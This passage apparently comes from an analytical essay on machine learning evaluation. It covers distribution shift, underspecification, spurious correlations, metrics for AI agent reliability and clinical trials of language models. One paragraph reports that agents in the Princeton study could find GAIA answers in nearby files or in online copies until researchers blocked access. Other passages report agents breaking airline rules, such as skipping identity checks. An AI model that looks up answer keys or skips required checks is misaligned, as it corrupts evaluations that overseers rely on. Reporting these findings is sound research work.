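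Recht and colleagues had suggested how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty and each model a skill, s, and let a model's chance of getting an image right depend on its skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties on a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

probit of accuracy = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

On a second test with harder images but the same spread of difficulty, the probit of every model's accuracy falls by the same amount. The models therefore keep their order, and plotting their probits on the second test against those on the first gives a line with a slope of 1.

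The published scores come close to this. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the probit rises by 0.79 on the original ImageNet test and 0.74 on the new one. From random features to PyramidNet, it rises by 1.08 on both versions of CIFAR-10. The slopes of 1.11 and 1.69 therefore seem to come mostly from measuring in percentage points. Models score further from 100% on the new tests, which are harder, and there the same improvement in skill adds more points. Recht and colleagues took the steep slopes as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy. On the probit scale, the gains carried over almost in full, but the change of images lowered the scores of better models about as much as those of worse ones.

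Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data do not follow a line for every shift. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. This fits their theoretical result that the line holds if a shift rescales the variation already in the data and can break if the shift adds another kind.

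### The exception in hospital slides

The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. A model must detect whether a small patch of tissue contains any tumour. It is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where staff stain and scan the tissue differently.

Models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Random guessing would score 50%, since the question is yes or no. A hospital choosing among these models by their test accuracy could not have told an excellent one from a useless one.

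The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs cannot be the only cause. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it. They also suspected that patches from the same slide or hospital are so similar that a large test set contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. When they imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with near-copies of a few images, results on shifted data became more variable too.

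### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain more generally how equal scores can hide such differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that determines a network's starting values).

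Their simplest illustration is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, each ill person infects β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days on average. Cases initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that rate can be estimated from the early data. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. They fit the early data equally well, so more careful testing on early cases would not help anyone choose between them. Yet about 30% of the population is ill at the peak under the first pair of values, compared with under 5% under the second.

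The same happened with real medical data when D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one variant from such a cluster with little effect on its accuracy. Each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. They did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their results varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on one group was close to choosing at random for the other.

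The team trained neural networks that differed only in details such as the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then gave sets of near-identical models "stress tests", which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. In every field they tried, including medical imaging and language, models with nearly the same score on the ordinary test performed differently on at least one stress test.

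This does not contradict the straight lines. Models with equal accuracy on ImageNet can rely on different features of an image and still do equally well on ImageNet-V2, if those features are about as useful there. Their accuracies diverge when a change in the data disturbs a feature that only some of them use. Differences in staining seem to have had this effect on the tissue classifiers.

More recent image models show the same thing when the shift is large. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well trained networks' internal features could separate classes of object absent from the training data. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the classes they were trained on differed markedly. The paper also compared older and newer versions of 20 designs from a public library. The newer version was always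 more accurate on ImageNet, but the older one sometimes did better on unfamiliar classes. Measurements of how the network arranged its features predicted these cases better than accuracy did. The result does not overturn the ImageNet-V2 findings, because recognising new classes is harder than recognising familiar ones in new pictures.

### Spurious cues

Underspecification means that the test cannot distinguish between models. Sometimes the test instead gives the wrong model a higher score, because the training data contain a cue that predicts the answer there and nowhere else. Researchers call such a cue a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand.

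Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures. A model that uses only the background scores 95%, while one that uses only the animal might score 92%, so a developer who goes by test accuracy will reject the second model. In new pictures where both animals are equally likely to stand on grass, the background model's accuracy falls to 50% and the other's stays at 92%.

Medical data contain cues like this. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Stanford HAI describes a similar problem with chest X-rays, where many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss the patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

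In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that models trained in the standard way relied on a spurious cue even when the task was easy enough to solve without it. They traced this to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that the cue creates in the data.

Accuracy on shifted data often rises with ordinary accuracy, which seems odd if spurious cues are common. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for conditions that reverse this relation. They took satellite images in which the region was a clue to the correct label, added random errors to the labels of half the training images, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ordinary accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was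 positive when the labels were clean, although the regional clue was still there, and positive but weaker when the models had not fully fitted the noisy labels.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that a model can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the answer. Those details do little harm on data similar to the training data, but they cause errors once a shift changes them. In their simulations, adding more training data with some wrong labels raised accuracy on similar data and lowered it on shifted data. The satellite experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but its 50% error rate is far higher than most developers would accept, so it provides little evidence of how often the reversal occurs.

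In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the straight lines reflect how the benchmarks are designed. A benchmark can test whether a model relies on a spurious cue only if the shifted data make that cue misleading, as when cows appear on sand. They worked out mathematically when a shift does this and showed that accuracy on the line then disappears. Yet most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the line. They call these datasets misspecified because a model that uses every cue in the training data can do well on them.

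Their proof seems a good reason not to cite ImageNet-V2 as evidence that a chest X-ray model will ignore chest tubes, but not a reason to dismiss the lines in general. The paper recommends using only benchmarks without the line for this purpose. Researchers who did so would be selecting the shifts on which accuracy is a poor guide, so their results could not show how common such shifts are in use. A developer needs to know whether the next hospital's data will be more like ImageNet-V2 or Camelyon17, which no general benchmark can establish.

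An overall line can also hide failures within a single dataset. Suppose ten more points of ordinary accuracy bring 15 more points on half of the shifted images and five fewer on the other half. The average still rises by five. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that searches standard benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. It found such groups, sometimes making up more than half of the shifted test, and the images in them shared recognisable features. The search looks for the worst case, so a typical user may not meet it. But an upgrade that improves the average would harm a developer whose customers' data resemble one of these groups.

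Benchmarks designed to expose spurious cues also have problems. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 methods for reducing reliance on such cues. The method that came first on Waterbirds, where birds appear on misleading backgrounds, came second to last on another benchmark, NICO++. They also found that spurious cues barely affect some of these benchmarks, so a high rank on those doesn't show that a method reduces reliance on the cues. They advise ignoring the average over benchmarks and choosing the method that does best on the benchmark most like the task at hand.

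### Models trained on the web

The line for ImageNet-V2 comes from models trained on the same images, whereas models trained on the web have no common training set. In 2021, Miller and colleagues had networks trained on ImageNet classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test than the usual line predicted. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, also lay slightly above the line. Further training on CIFAR-10 raised a network's accuracy on both tests and put it back on the line. Apparently part of the usual drop comes from learning the peculiarities of one dataset, and a model that never trained on that dataset avoids it. The rest of the drop remained, since the new images are harder for these models too.

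Rewording a benchmark's questions is the nearest equivalent, for language models, to rebuilding a test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' scores on the original questions with their scores on several paraphrases of each. Accuracy changed with the wording, and the study concludes that benchmarks may overstate what models can do. The models' ranking stayed largely the same. On older benchmarks, more models seemed to do better with the original wording, as one would expect if the questions had been on the web for longer, but the trend was not statistically significant.

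The reasoning that Recht and colleagues applied to ImageNet helps to interpret this result. If only a few models had memorised the original questions, their scores should have fallen furthest and they should have dropped in the ranking. The stable ranking suggests that no model benefited much more from memorisation than the others. It does not establish whether all of them had memorised some of the questions or whether paraphrasing made the questions slightly harder, just as the ImageNet experiment could not rule out an equal loss for every model.

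A stable ranking can also be less informative than it looks when the models vary widely in size, because a 70-billion-parameter model will usually beat a 1-billion-parameter model however the questions are worded. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) partly addresses this. It compares original and revised tests of common sense on 23 openly available models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and adds three tests of factual and general language knowledge to separate general ability from common sense. It also recalculates its correlations on many random resamples of the models to show how far a result depends on the particular models in the study.

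Paraphrasing a question is a mild covariate shift, since the topic and the right answer stay the same. New tasks can reveal more, as the private Witness games did for Claude Opus 5. For systems that take in several kinds of input, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* adds tests in which one kind is corrupted or missing, such as a video without sound. A company that expects users to ask different questions, not just reworded benchmark questions, needs test items drawn from those users' requests.

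## Reliability as distinct from accuracy

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the wording is identical. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times. The first always solves the same nine tasks and never solves the tenth, while the second solves each task 90% of the time. Both have an accuracy of 90%, although only the first agent's results are the same on every attempt.

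Three other measures can. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed
- outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time

An evaluator calculates each one task by task and then averages over the tasks.

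| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Second agent | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

An airline would probably prefer the first agent for handling refunds. Its staff could identify the one kind of request the agent can't handle and process those requests themselves, whereas the second agent might fail any customer. The second agent is better for work that someone can easily repeat and check. Even without a checker, taking the most common of five answers would raise its success rate from 90% to at least 99.1%, but wouldn't change the first agent's.

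The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how well the best answer can be identified. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by 54% on average, compared with using the benchmark's top model throughout at the same cost. Choosing among several attempts as well cut them by 82%, but this second figure assumes a judge who recognises every correct answer and costs nothing. Without such a judge, a high pass@k mostly shows that there is a correct answer among the attempts.

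### Four dimensions of reliability

The most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents, most of which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

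Consistency is how similar an agent's behaviour is when it repeats a task under the same conditions. It includes outcome consistency, as defined above, and how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs. An agent might edit a program before testing it on one run, and test it before editing on the next. This variation makes its work harder to audit even if both runs succeed.

Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

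robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. The researchers calculate this ratio for three kinds of change: faults in the agent's tools, new data formats, and reworded instructions.

Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. After each task, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They sort the tasks into bins by confidence and calculate

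calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If an agent says 90% on a group of tasks and succeeds on 55% of them, the gap for that bin is 0.35. Calibration alone is not enough, though. An agent that says 70% every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives users no help in deciding which results to check. A second metric therefore measures whether confidence separates successes from failures:

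discrimination = share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success

Random confidence would score about 0.5. For the overall predictability score, Rabanser and colleagues use a third metric that depends on both qualities. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters have long used.

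Safety here means keeping to rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and limiting the damage when the agent breaks one:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent can complete its task and still lose points. In one of the paper's examples, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already had the booking reference.

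The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because averaging could hide rare disasters. An otherwise well-behaved agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time should not be able to make up for that by being consistent.

This solves only part of the problem, since the safety score is itself an average. The agent with a 1% catastrophe rate gets 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a trivial violation in 4% of its tasks. Anyone choosing between them would need to know how many of the violations were severe.

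### The Princeton experiment

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a booking database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26. Faulty tasks distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

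According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they made tool calls fail at random, or renamed data fields and changed date formats. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

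AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* presented an earlier draft of the study, with results for 14 models. The final version corrected two problems in that draft. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, agents could find the answers to the GAIA benchmark in a file stored next to the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both. Looking up answers would have raised accuracy, and probably consistency too, since the answer is the same on every run.

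The other problem was the formula for outcome consistency. The draft divided the variation between an agent's runs by the largest variation possible at the agent's success rate. But when each result is either right or wrong, the success rate alone determines the variation, so the ratio should always have been 1. A small-sample correction pushed it above 1, and the researchers' software turned the resulting negative scores into zeros. A task that an agent solved four times out of five therefore got the same score as one it solved twice. The new formula gives these tasks scores of 0.36 and 0.04.

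The table shows results for three of the models. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark*. Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so the differences between the columns reflect model size as well as release date.

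| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
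| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of actions, than on the open web.

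Calibration and rule-following improved most. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, though their violations were not much less severe. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64.1% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.7, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Outcome consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think this may be because larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

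Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at identifying which of their answers are wrong. This second ability, called discrimination, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

Rewording the instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than tool failures did. Averaged over the 15 models on the tracker, agents kept 86% of their accuracy when instructions were reworded, 95% when data formats changed and 97% when tools failed. GPT-5.2 was an exception on GAIA, where it lost more of its accuracy to tool faults (38%) than to rewording (27%). Most of GPT-5.5's higher reliability on GAIA came from handling tool faults better.

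However, the comparison may overstate how well the agents handle faults. The researchers set 20% of tool calls to fail, but in the code printed in the paper, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would get past all three retries, so the agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls.

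The paraphrases also test more than wording. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Other paraphrases could have lost information.

### How much accuracy explains

Rabanser and colleagues describe all four dimensions as independent of capability. This is true in the sense that two equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, as the two agents at the start of the section do. But in the paper's data, reliability usually improves as accuracy rises. The correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker and about 0.76 on GAIA alone.

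Part of this correlation is built into the metrics. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task has a calibration score of 1 minus the distance between its accuracy and 0.9. It would score 0.305 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on τ-bench and 0.895 with GPT-5.5's. The models' actual scores were 0.329 and 0.890. An agent that stayed equally confident but succeeded more often could therefore have produced nearly all of the apparent improvement in calibration between the two models.

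Higher accuracy alone is less likely to explain the improvement in calibration on GAIA. At an accuracy of 33.2%, an agent that always claimed 90% confidence would have a calibration score of 0.43. GPT-5.2 scored 0.81, so it must have lowered its confidence to something much closer to its actual success rate. Discrimination is a better guide here than calibration because it doesn't rise automatically with accuracy, and it didn't change on GAIA.

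Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. For a task with success rate p, the corrected formula divides the variance, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25. This puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but dividing by a constant does not remove the effect of accuracy. The paper's appendix still describes the metric as adjusted for accuracy, which is what the old formula was meant to achieve.

An agent with overall accuracy a has a consistency of at least (2a − 1)² over many runs, and it scores exactly that when its chance of success is the same on every task. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. At 80% it must be at least 0.36, at 90% at least 0.64 and at 99% at least 0.96. The minimum is also high for agents that usually fail, so one with 10% accuracy scores at least 0.64. Claude 3 Haiku has a consistency of 0.84 on GAIA largely because it nearly always fails.

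A fairer comparison would measure how far an agent is from the lowest value its accuracy allows:

adjusted consistency = (outcome consistency − lowest possible) / (1 − lowest possible)

The first agent in the opening example has an adjusted consistency of 1 and the second has 0, although they are equally accurate. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.64, GPT-5.2 scores 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scores 0.57. The lack of progress across these three models supports the Princeton group's conclusion. But across all 15 agents, more accurate agents tend to be more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.5 between accuracy and adjusted consistency on GAIA. There are large exceptions. The four most accurate agents score between 0.76 and 0.81, but an agent that gets only 25.7% of the questions right also scores 0.76.

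The claim that reliability rose only a little also depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku fails 83% of the tasks and still has an overall reliability of 0.69, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. Later models therefore have limited room to improve on its reliability. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 54 points and reliability by 15. Reliability lagged by much less relative to the room for improvement, since the error rate fell by about 65% and the distance from perfect reliability fell by about 48%.

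### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability still needs to be measured, against the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence on every task. But they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and that benchmark designers keep writing harder tasks as models improve. Below 100%, one agent may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developers can find and fix the problems, while an equally accurate one fails on different tasks in each run.

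Their reply is convincing at the accuracy levels they measured. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so a buyer learns something new by measuring it. At 99% accuracy, a buyer learns much less from it, so the objection is stronger for routine jobs that agents already do almost perfectly.

Rabanser and colleagues may even have conceded too much, because perfect accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee robustness. An agent could solve every task as originally worded and fail when a customer words the request differently. Perfect accuracy does not guarantee safety either, as the agent that skipped the identity check shows. A version of the objection could hold if "capable" meant succeeding under every wording and condition while obeying every rule. But that definition would include most of reliability, and a developer would still have to run the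 same tests to find out whether a model met it.

The results are mixed for the argument's fourth premise, that robustness and reliability do not come with accuracy by themselves. Agents that gained accuracy generally gained reliability too. But higher accuracy did not guarantee that an agent would be more consistent or able to identify its wrong answers.

None of this shows what caused the improvements. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, which would explain why these improved while consistency did not, but they note that the companies keep their training methods secret. If this suspicion is right, accuracy and reliability are correlated partly because the same developers who improved accuracy also worked separately on reliability.

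### Limits and other evidence

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks are few for measuring small differences. The published τ-bench scores also seem to come from three runs per task instead of five. The accuracies in the table correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes out of 78 attempts, and none matches a whole number of successes out of 130. With three runs per task, GPT-5.5's gain in outcome consistency over GPT-5.2 would be a difference of one task, since GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The average severity of GPT-5.5's violations would likewise be based on five conversations.

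The way the researchers ran the models may have affected the trend in consistency. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and the researchers switched this off where they could. Some variation remained because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. Developers don't let users switch off the randomness in reasoning models, so those models ran with it on. Since many newer models are reasoning models, the newer models may look less consistent than they would have under the same conditions as the older ones.

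Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. They say that another scaffold could give a quite different reliability profile, and they plan to test commercial ones such as Claude Code. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%, which suggests that the choice of scaffold could matter a great deal. The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older and weaker than most of the models it assessed. The researchers list human checks of those judgements as future work.

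In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that results can vary widely between runs. They gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model, the instructions for a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 separate scripts. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, which neither the model nor the original human contestants could see. The organisers had generated the data, so they knew the true effects.

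Three of the scripts did not run. Eight did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, and none matched the best. Five had very large errors, typically ranging from 3 to 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The worst scripts contained subtle conceptual mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most error. The model also changed its method between runs with identical instructions, using one family of methods in eleven scripts and another in eight.

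This experiment measures the size of errors, which the Princeton metrics only approximate because GAIA and τ-bench score each attempt as right or wrong and rely on a model to judge how large the error is. An average would be useless here, because the mean error of the 17 working scripts, about 19 billion standard deviations, is not representative of any of them.

The comparison with people is weaker because each human team chose which entry to submit, while the researchers kept every script the model wrote. The human entries also came from different teams, so their variation does not show how much one statistician would vary over 20 attempts. The study covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. A coding agent that could run its script on a sample of the data would probably notice an error of a billion standard deviations, but it might not notice an error of three standard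 deviations.

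## Whether benchmark scores predict results for users

In the Princeton experiment, a language model played the airline's customers. Most tests of accuracy and reliability also leave out the people who will use the system, so they cannot confirm or refute the argument's third premise, that test accuracy does not determine how well a system performs in use. Researchers have tested this premise more directly by giving AI systems to patients, health workers and programmers and measuring the results.

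### From a score to a benefit

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality people take it to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Language models now score very well on medical licensing exams. These exams may be valid tests of medical knowledge but poor tests of whether a model can help a sick person decide what to do.

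To get from an exam score to a benefit for patients, one has to make at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | In the exam | With a patient at home |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | A doctor writes a complete description of the case | The patient mentions some of the symptoms, over several messages |
| Same users | The model's answer is final | The patient decides which suggestions to believe |
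| Same outcome | The answer matches a key | The patient recovers |
| Same surrounding work | Answering is the whole job | Somebody still has to examine and treat the patient |

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) sort the assumptions needed to predict users' results from benchmark scores by the data required to check them. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the questions, and a developer can check them by comparing real conversations with the test. Outcome assumptions concern what people do after the conversation and how they fare, so checking them requires data from outside the conversations.

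A randomised trial tests all four assumptions together. Researchers randomly choose who gets the system, then compare those people with the ones who do not.

### People asking about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five responses from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

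Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models, so if the people with models succeeded a third of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a response, and overall they chose correctly only 43% of the time.

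The models scored 94.9% on their own, but people using them scored 34.5%, so the models' scores were a poor predictor of users' results. For somebody deciding whether to offer the public a chatbot, the comparison with the control group matters more, and the chatbot users did worse than that group.

Some of the loss occurred before the users made any decision. The table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

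| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ ranked last on the full scenarios and first in conversations with people. The conversation figures have margins of error of about six points either way, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the stable rankings found among image classifiers will extend to such conversations.

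Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

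Participants also had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to divide the gap into steps:

- Starting from 95%, replacing the doctors' description with a single message from a patient lowers the success rate to 83%.
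- Spreading the exchange over several messages lowers it to 64%.
- Leaving the final answer to the user lowers it to 34%.

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the gap to task assumptions and the last 30 to outcome assumptions. A benchmark built from real patients' conversations could therefore have revealed about half the gap. The split is approximate, and the sizes of the first two steps depend on their order. The researchers also warn that the figures may not apply to other settings.

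Bean and colleagues also tried two ways of predicting the users' results without human participants. They scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then replaced the participants with language models told to act as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people. They were also much too uniform. For 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose the wrong one.

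The participants acted out an illness from a written description. Someone in real pain could check their symptoms to answer the model's questions, but might also be too frightened to describe them clearly. The trial is strong evidence that exam scores can be misleading, but weaker evidence of the exact success rate among real patients.

### Health workers with an AI checker

Professionals know which details to give a model and should be better at judging its advice, but they don't always benefit from it. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

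Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check the work of its clinical officers, who see most of its patients and have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks an officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open a red alert before continuing, but makes all the decisions.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to officers who had the AI tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 visits in all. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of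 the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

Much of the work went into fitting the model into a consultation, which a benchmark score for the model would not have measured. In an earlier version, officers had to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers would have learned to ignore red alerts if there were too many, so Penda had to relax its standard for a complete medical history. It also prioritized a fast reply over the extra ability of reasoning models.

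Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested the tool in a trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The model was GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), which also interviewed a health worker who credits the tool with catching a child's illness she would otherwise have missed.

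The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The health worker's story may well be true, since a tool can help some patients without changing the overall rate enough for a trial to detect.

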